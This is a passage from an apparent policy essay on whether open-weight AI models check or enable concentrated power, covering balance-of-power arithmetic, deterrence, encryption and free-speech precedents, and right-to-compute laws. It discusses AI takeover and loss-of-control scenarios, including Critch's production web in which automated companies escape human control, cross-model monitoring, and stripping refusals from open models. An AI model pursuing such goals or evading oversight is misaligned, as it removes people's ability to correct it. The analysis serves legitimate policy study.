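| 25% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% | 67% | 100% | Impossible |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and power includes chips, money, weapons and legal authority as well as AI models. For example, concentrated computing power could make the condition hard to meet. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together could have about 80% of the world's computing power within five years. If they had 40% each, everyone else would have 20%. Even with a = 1, the rest of the world could stop one of the two companies only with the other's help.

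The number of holders also affects the result. If three holders have 20% each, two of them must act against the leader. When each independently has a 60% probability of joining, enough will join about 65% of the time. If the same 60% share is split among sixty holders with 1% each, forty must join, and the chance falls to 18%. With an 80% probability of joining, the sixty succeed more than 99% of the time and the three about 90%. Dividing the share among many small holders therefore improves the chance of success only if each holder is likely enough to join.

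Real holders do not decide independently. Each would prefer someone else to take the risk, and may wait to see who moves first, as soldiers do during a coup.

### What could hold the balance

Deterrence might keep a world with several strong AI holders stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a few powerful states deterring each other. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and expects that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". It also proposes keeping the weights of dangerous models from spreading, so few would hold strong AI.

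*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argues that this threat is not credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Their intelligence about each other's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

Open weights would change this kind of deterrence in two ways. A state that already had a comparable model would have less reason to fear a rival's monopoly, at least until the rival built something better. Sabotage would also be less effective, because it can stop a training run in a data centre but cannot remove a model that thousands of people have copied. Deterrence between states also does little to protect people from a power grab by their own ruler. A foreign government is unlikely to attack data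 centres over a president's decision to postpone an election, and the threat of an attack could give the president an excuse for emergency powers.

A coalition inside the country would fit that case better. It could include courts, regional governments, companies and unions, each with its own AI. The leader's best response would be to win over some of the coalition's members. If a holder with 10% of all power changed sides in the example above, the leader would have 50%, and all the others would have to unite to match it. The AI companies' record in 2026 is not encouraging, since within hours of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal.

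Trade can discourage holders from attacking each other, because a leader who needs another country's chips or machines harms himself by attacking it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries.

Governments can also exploit other countries' dependence on closed models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now works for OpenAI, discussed this in a March interview, Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. He said foreign officials worry that an American president angry with Brazil, for example, might turn off Brazilian public services that run on closed American models. Published weights would prevent this, though Brazil would still need chips. Ball also wants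 a commodity market for computing power, similar to the spot and futures markets for electricity. This might make it easier for smaller holders to buy capacity, but a rich leading holder could still outbid them.

Models from different makers could also monitor each other, as Forethought recommends, but this depends on the models failing in different ways. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that one unusual case can make many similar AI agents fail together. They all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which a human supervisor can easily mistake for genuine agreement. Open weights could make this worse if everyone chose the same model. If a thousand organisations independently ran Kimi K3, every copy could have the same hidden flaw or loyalty.

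### How the balance could break

Well-known forecasts give little help in judging whether such a world is stable. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes them for describing struggles between one or two leading laboratories and governments while leaving out widely distributed open models. It expected Meta to keep publishing its models out of conviction, but Meta has since kept Muse Spark closed. Its criticism still applies to any forecast that ignores the many other actors who hold strong models.

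Competition might make developers less careful. A laboratory six months ahead of its rivals can spend four months testing a model and still release it first. If its lead is only two months, the same testing would put it behind. Its rivals face the same choice, so all of them may test less than they would like.

Trust between the companies could reduce this pressure. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses a paper on such races, *Racing to Ruin*, in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). Companies would need to share information about the state of their AI development, and have tools to verify that information and any promised slowdown. He compares this to nuclear arms control. Open weights help only partly, because rivals can test a published model but cannot see what a company is training next.

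In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reasons that if the best closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people intended, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn people about dangerous open models and prepare a defence. But as with Toner's adaptation buffer, those months would also help an insider who wanted to seize power.

One holder could also upset the balance if its power keeps growing even a little faster than the others'. If the leader's power doubles every four months and everyone else's every five, a leader that starts with 40% of all power would have just over 50% after a year. With a = 1, no coalition could then stop it.

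In March Ball expected the American laboratories to "really take off" over the next five years, because their advantages in chips, data and internal use of AI would compound. He was optimistic about open models only in the longer run. So far, public evidence doesn't show the gap widening. In July Ball judged Kimi K3 roughly equal, in coding sessions, to the best public models of early 2026, and its successor came even closer to the leader. But less than a year has passed, and these comparisons cover only public models.

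Conflict could also begin by accident. Experiments described in *AI as Strategist* (2026), which RAND lists among its researchers' outside publications, suggest that AI systems might trade dozens of strategic moves a day. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn towards conflict as they respond to each other's moves, and human decision-makers might only be able to watch.

The Cuban missile crisis shows why time to deliberate matters. If the crisis had been compressed into 31 hours, as Forethought imagines, Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who argued against launching a nuclear torpedo, would have had less than an hour to persuade his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

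More holders create more chances for accidental conflict. A group of n holders has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two holders make one pair, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious accidental conflict each year, the yearly chance of at least one would be 0.1% with two holders, about 4% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. This estimate exaggerates the danger for a hundred holders, because most of them would have no weapons and no dispute with each other. It is more realistic for ten states with automated armies.

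The attacker's advantage may also grow. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even if people learn to protect infrastructure, human bodies will remain about as vulnerable as they are now. AI-driven science may produce new weapons of mass destruction. According to the post, it is easy to worry too much about terrorists, and a more central risk is that a state such as North Korea gains the ability to kill billions. In the condition above, a state with only 2% of all power would be impossible to check if its weapons gave it an advantage of 50, because c would have to be 50 × 2/98, or 102%. That state could blackmail the world, though it could not govern it.

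These dangers are a reason to reduce a, the attacker's advantage, as well as recruit allies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The United States would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. This strategy suits a world with open weights better than one that depends on few states having strong models. However, an army's new defences against foreign rivals could also help a ruler grab power at home, while resilient hospitals, power grids and communications would help him much less.

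### Harm with no single culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a disaster that nobody plans. Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies use it to build software that can do managers' jobs. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other and use robots to build almost anything, until this "production web" no longer needs anything from companies outside it.

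People do well at first because the goods are plentiful and cheap. The companies adopt digital currencies that banks and regulators cannot follow. Courts find it hard to identify any harm because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who are paying low prices. By the time everyone realises the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

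Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The story still ends the same way because the competitive pressure remains.

He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it continues even if someone disturbs it and it doesn't matter much who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people can lead the way. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member not to come.

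Open weights would be a poor safeguard against a disaster like this, since there is no plotter to expose or resist. They might also speed it up. Critch's story begins with researchers publishing an algorithm that many companies adopt, and cheap access to strong models would let more companies automate sooner. A monopolist could slow automation, but might also use that position to seize power.

One objection is that a company whose AI really served its owners would not pursue production for its own sake. Its automated chief executive would warn the board and help it negotiate limits with other companies. But the board might tell it to stop asking for approval, because frequent meetings made the company slower than its rivals. Each board could want every company to slow down and still be afraid to do so alone. Governments have sometimes solved such problems with rules that apply to every competitor,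 so the outcome is not inevitable.

Critch wants to give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people and also to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admits that nobody has yet worked out what that level is for any industry.

People could lose control without dying out. This is often called gradual disempowerment, after the title of a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Forethought points out that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, which suggests how it might happen. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a practical reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If automated companies paid most of the taxes, officials might give the companies more attention. Elections could continue and nobody would need to break a law, but strikes would achieve little and voters would have fewer ways to punish a government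 that ignored them.

Giving everyone an open model would not restore this bargaining power. A citizen's copy could explain a law or draft a complaint, but its labour would be worth little when a company could run a million identical copies. Most of the income would go to the owners of chips, factories and land. Laws that gave people a share of it would probably do more to preserve their influence, and voters would have a better chance of passing them while the economy still needed their work.

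A 2026 RAND paper on the risks of AI that is already widely distributed argues that the debate about frontier models neglects millions of other models, agents and applications, which are spreading faster than any government can track. It argues that machines make even ordinary intelligence powerful because they are fast and cheap to run, have enormous memories, and can be copied and adapted quickly. AI is gradually entering decision-making, communication and political discussion in largely invisible ways.

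The author goes further and calls this ecosystem a distributed superintelligence that already exists, since it collectively has capabilities that no single model has. That seems an exaggeration if it suggests a common purpose, because a million assistants with different users do not act as one strategist. But harm doesn't require a common purpose, as Critch's story shows. The author concludes that governments must also oversee open models and agents, with different methods from those they use for a few laboratories. Those methods would also have to work without giving governments surveillance powers that a ruler could use against opponents.

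### Whether open models lead to state-run AI

Ball's more famous objection to open weights is that they deter investment in AI. In an X post on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he called open models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*). He thinks one probable outcome of a world dominated by open models is "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", where AI is a public good that the state provides as infrastructure.

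Ball argues that once a company publishes its weights, others can sell access to the same model without having paid to train it. Investors may then refuse to fund the next model, leaving the state as the only funder. He wrote that every advocate of open weights he had met ultimately conceded this. He said that while he was in government, many of them lobbied him to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away.

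Ball's employer, OpenAI, earns its money mainly from closed models and so has an interest in this argument. But Ball had already called a world of commoditised models "really bleak" in the March interview, and Mowshowitz thinks the July post was consistent with what Ball had said before joining the company.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Companies sometimes give away one product to sell another, as Google does with Android. Mowshowitz accepts this example but doubts that the strategy would work at the present cost of AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models, made a similar point to Ball in March, saying that no company has ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. Moonshot's licence terms for large resellers of K3 partly address this problem.

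If Ball is right about the money, open weights could undermine the diversity they are supposed to protect. Thousands of organisations might run the same model while one government decided whether to build the next one and what to train it on.

State funding could come from more than one state. In March, Ball and Lambert discussed a consortium of companies, sovereign wealth funds and pension funds. Ball said that Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, considers a global consortium inevitable. Ball thought this would probably be bad for the world too, and called it democratic socialism rather than communism. But a consortium would clearly be better than a national programme at preventing power grabs, because no single head of state could shut it down or secretly direct it.

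Ball also fears governments that take over closed laboratories. He said in the same interview that nationalising America's leading AI companies could be among the most tyrannical things ever to happen there. He expects officials to want control of AI partly for legitimate security reasons and partly because citizens could use it to challenge them. He therefore called open weights "the insurance policy". However, he now thinks the strongest open models will soon be too dangerous to publish unless there is a major advance in safety.

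His two positions are compatible if open models remain a fallback in a market where private companies still earn enough to build better closed models. People would use the closed models most of the time and turn to the open ones if the government seized the laboratories or cut off access. Someone would still have to pay for new open models in the meantime, and Ball admitted in March that he did not know which institutions would fund them.

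## Comparisons with encryption and armed citizens

Dean Ball called open weights an insurance policy against the state. Some Americans have argued for more than two centuries that privately owned guns protect them from tyranny. Since the 1990s, many programmers have made a similar claim for encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In both cases, people hold something that the government cannot easily take back. Whether the comparisons help the case for open weights depends on what guns and encryption did, and on how closely AI resembles them.

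### The encryption disputes of the 1990s

Encryption software and model weights are both information that anyone can copy, so a government that wants to control them has to control publication. The United States tried this with encryption and largely gave up, and the internet became safer for ordinary business. Supporters of open weights expect controls on models to fail in the same way, and think people will be better off when they do.

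In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it and usually got one only for versions with short keys. The 40-bit keys in exported web browsers had about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying values on idle computers. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had already released a far stronger program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book during this period, because the export rules did not cover books.

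In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip for domestic use. It would encrypt telephone calls with a cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA). Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a data field containing the key for that call, encrypted with another key that the government held (Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). Police with permission for a wiretap could decrypt the field and listen to the call. The design was classified, and critics objected that nobody should trust a system that independent experts have not examined. Citizendium's *Clipper chip* traces this rule to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs.

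In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same scheme. The receiving chip checked that the field was valid before decrypting anything, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average. The conversation would still be encrypted, and the police would find nothing useful in the field. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the system still met its basic aim and that nobody had to use it. AT&T said that Clipper telephones, unlike the card, gave users no access to the field, according to a press article archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Few customers wanted a telephone to which the government held a key, and the plan faded. In 2000 the government dropped most of its export limits on encryption.

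Both supporters and opponents of open weights can cite Blaze's discovery. An outsider with a copy found a serious weakness in a system that officials had asked the public to trust, which is what supporters hope researchers will do with published weights. But opponents can point out that the weakness let users disable the safeguard and keep the rest of the system, much as people can train the refusals out of an open model.

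### What strong encryption did and did not protect

Strong encryption now protects card payments, medical records and the private messages of billions of people. In 2016 WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages so that even the company could not read them. This makes it much harder for a government to read everyone's conversations.

Governments found other ways to get much of the information. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, which reveal who called whom, and obtaining emails and files from the companies that stored them. Spyware such as Pegasus reads messages on the phone itself, where they are no longer encrypted. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud backups in Britain after the government reportedly demanded access. Encryption has therefore protected people better against mass interception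 than against a state targeting one opponent. It also did not stop elected leaders in Hungary or Turkey from weakening the checks on their power.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because encryption gives the weaker side an enormous advantage. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer trying a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If a government bought a thousand times as many computers, the user could cancel the gain with very little extra work by adding ten bits to the key, which multiplies the number of possible values by 1,024. With AI, citizens have no similarly easy way to cancel a government's advantage in chips.

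Encryption also ages more slowly than open models. The AES cipher, which the American government adopted in 2001, remains secure, while a two-year-old open model is far behind the frontier.

Encryption mainly hides things. Criminals use it to conceal evidence, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but the gangs have to break in by other means first. A model can help with the break-in, so even if encryption spread without disaster, that is weak evidence about models that can attack. The history of encryption does show how badly export controls work against information that foreigners can also produce.

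### Whether weights are speech

The encryption disputes also produced the legal argument that computer code is speech, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution therefore limits the government's power to stop people from publishing it. This matters for power grabs because, if the argument holds, a president who wanted to end the release of open models would have to justify the ban in court.

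How hard a rule would be to defend in court depends on which test the judge applied. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most rules fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary.

The best-known case is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the program or his paper about it. A district court and a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit both ruled for him, and the panel compared source code to mathematicians' equations. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government settled and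 let Bernstein publish (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts have followed its reasoning. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that the First Amendment covered a program for copying DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing it.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the slogan "code is speech" is too broad. In his view, the Bernstein panel protected source code because programmers write it partly for other people to read. Nobody reads weights, which only tell a machine what to do. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, almost every object and action would be speech.

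Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but he thinks this rarely matters because most people use hosted services. It could matter a great deal in a power grab, because a ruler would take over or switch off the hosted services first.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights are data, not instructions. They encode a huge collection of writing that people chose and weighted, and American courts protect editors who compile other people's words. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ sharply from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. He thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the pits on a compact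 disc either. He adds that strict scrutiny does not always defeat a law, especially one about national security.

His argument fits a model's general knowledge and opinions better than its hacking skill. Developers produce much of that skill by letting a model practise on software and rewarding success, which is hard to describe as editing anyone's words. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein conclude that a state could keep a model from the public because of what it does, such as helping to design a biological weapon. The First Amendment may still block the abuses a would-be ruler would be most likely to commit. The three writers expect courts to strike down a law that forbade AI to criticise the government, and they think a regulator who rejected every safety certificate unread might also lose in court.

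Other defenders of a right to AI base it on the user's rights. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. The Supreme Court applied that right to foreign material in 1965, striking down a law that withheld mailed communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. The same reasoning might cover Chinese models, even though their developers probably have no First Amendment rights. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues more broadly that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, side with Rozenshtein in treating distribution as conduct.

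The closest recent ruling concerns files for 3D-printing firearms. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged a New Jersey law against sharing them. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against the company. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, described the opinion as breaking "fresh ground" on computer code. The court held that some code is protected as speech, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the ruling still improved technology companies' chances, because it accepted that code can be speech. The court refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New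 Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code needs any special sign of expressiveness to be protected.

Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer that published weights for people to run might well lose, but it would have a better argument if it published them for researchers to study the model's politics. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Ball urged lawyers to look for the strongest facts for such a case and to get beyond "'code is speech' copium" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

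In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include the protections that speech would get, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, accept prompt review by a judge and carry the burden of proof. With similar rules for AI, a president's testing agency could not block a model by leaving the application unanswered.

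Free-speech rights can also protect the people who might seize power. SpaceXAI is challenging a California law that requires AI companies to summarise their training data, arguing that it forces the company to speak. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad victory could endanger SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover internal models.

### Armed citizens as a check on the state

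Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that defenders of open weights say "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which adapts an old slogan against gun control. He calls them the "good guy with an AI" people. The slogan is about crime rather than tyranny, the subject of the older argument for private guns.

James Madison argued in 1788 that armed citizens could resist a federal army. In *Federalist* No. 46, an essay defending the proposed Constitution, he estimated that the country could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, or 17 to 20 for each soldier. He also counted on the citizens fighting under officers they had chosen and state governments they trusted. He thought Europeans lacked both this organization and the weapons.

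AI reverses Madison's ratio of armed citizens to federal soldiers. A company with a million chips would have more than 60 times as many as a thousand newspapers with 16 each. Madison's point about state governments applies better to AI, because states have courts, police and elected officials who can act on what they learn from an independent model.

Sanford Levinson, a liberal law professor, revived the argument in *The Embarrassing Second Amendment* (1989). He accused fellow scholars of neglecting the amendment, which protects a right to "keep and bear arms", because they feared it might mean what gun owners said it meant. He answered the objection that rifles are useless against a modern army by arguing that armed people need not defeat the state. They only have to make repression dangerous for the state, as fighters in Northern Ireland had done against Britain. A ruler must then consider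 that some of his soldiers will be killed and others may refuse to go, but these risks would be much smaller if he could send robots.

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that individuals may keep a handgun at home for self-defence, whether or not they belong to a militia. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, agreed that the founders valued the militia partly as a safeguard against tyranny. But he held that the right covers only weapons in common use and that the government may ban "dangerous and unusual" ones. He conceded that small arms might be useless against bombers and tanks, so the right survived even though the weapons it covers may no longer serve one of its original purposes. Courts could limit a right to AI in the same way, protecting models that fit on a laptop while letting the government ban any model powerful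 enough to hinder it.

### Whether armed populations prevent tyranny

The best-known evidence on how people resist governments comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a regime, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla war. Large, varied crowds were also more likely to persuade soldiers and officials to change sides.

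One weakness of the comparison is that violent campaigns may face harsher regimes, since people may take up arms only where peaceful protest has no chance. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this, but no adjustment can remove all such differences. Critics also object that many campaigns in the nonviolent group included riots or had armed allies. Success has also become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that since 2010 fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded.

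These figures also leave out deterrence, which is hard to measure. If an armed population discouraged a leader from attempting a takeover, there would be no campaign to count. But widespread gun ownership is clearly not enough by itself. Many Iraqi households had guns under Saddam Hussein, who ruled for 24 years until a foreign invasion removed him.

Armed citizens can also seize power themselves. In 1898 a white supremacist mob in Wilmington, North Carolina, killed many Black residents, forced the elected city government to resign and installed its own leaders. The state and federal governments let the result stand.

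Chenoweth and Stephan's work suggests that citizens rarely win by matching the state's weapons. They win when many people take part and some of the ruler's helpers desert. Independent open-weight models could help more people take part by translating, planning and checking official claims, but they can't bring about desertions if machines have replaced the helpers.

### Orwell's rule

George Orwell offered a more general theory in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. In his view, the musket made the American and French revolutions possible because it was efficient and people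 could make it almost anywhere. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build an atomic bomb, so he expected a few huge states to dominate everyone else.

AI is hard to place on his scale because its costs are so uneven.

| | Musket or rifle | Atomic bomb | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the first one | Many countries | Three or four, in Orwell's estimate | A few companies |
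| Cost of another copy | About the same as the first | Very high | Almost nothing |
| Cost of using it on a large scale | Low, since rifles need little ammunition | High | High, since every working copy needs chips |
| How long it stays useful | Decades | Decades | Months to a few years |

In "You and the Atom Bomb" (1945), George Orwell argued that ordinary people have a chance against the powerful when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple. Open-weight models are cheap to copy, but the dominant model usually belongs to a closed laboratory. The supply of open models is also less secure than the supply of rifles was. Small nations could fight for independence with smuggled rifles because scores of countries made them, but only a few developers make strong open models, and they can stop making them.

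Howard hoped in 2023 that volunteers would pool their gaming computers to train models, as people had already done for protein research. That would have made AI more like the musket. But so far, the strongest open models have come from companies with large data centres. Howard also objected to the word "proliferation", which is usually applied to nuclear weapons, when the ordinary words for copying software are "installing" or "sharing". He is right that the word assumes the answer, but so does comparing models to pens and computers.

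Orwell argued that expensive weapons tend to favour despotism and cheap ones tend to favour ordinary people, though he said there would be exceptions. The period since 1945 is a large one, because the number of democracies has grown several times over while tanks, bombers and nuclear missiles have dominated warfare. The age of the musket, a cheap weapon, was also an age of slavery and colonial conquest. Laws, wealth and the loyalty of armies can evidently outweigh the cost of weapons.

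George Orwell did not think cheap weapons were safe either. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as "a bicycle or an alarm clock", it might have ended the police state, but it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have begun to write a similar idea into law, starting with Montana, whose governor signed a bill on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right to own and use computing tools on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. If the state or a local government restricts lawful private use of these tools in a way that infringes those rights, it must show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This is close to the strict scrutiny that Paradis wants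 for language models.

The act defines computational resources as almost anything that processes information, including software, algorithms and machine learning, so it covers a company's data centre and probably a downloaded model. A laboratory could try to use it against a state rule that limited what its leaders did with their strongest model. The compelling interests listed in the act do not include preventing concentrated power, though the list is not complete. The act requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk policy. The enacted text does not require a shutdown mechanism, although the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) praises the law for requiring one.

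The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills, promotes a version for other states and says it shifts the burden of proof from citizens to the government. Gizmodo reported a concern that such laws make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI just as companies are building enormous data centres. The idea has spread slowly. A New Hampshire bill went to further study instead of becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, and a measure in Idaho failed in committee. Legislators in Ohio and South Carolina introduced their own bills.

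Montana's act could stop a governor from banning open models without good evidence. It does not bind the federal government, so it would not have affected the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, and a later legislature could repeal it. The act also does not provide hardware, so a Montanan who wanted to exercise the right to run Kimi K3 would still have to get 16 chips.
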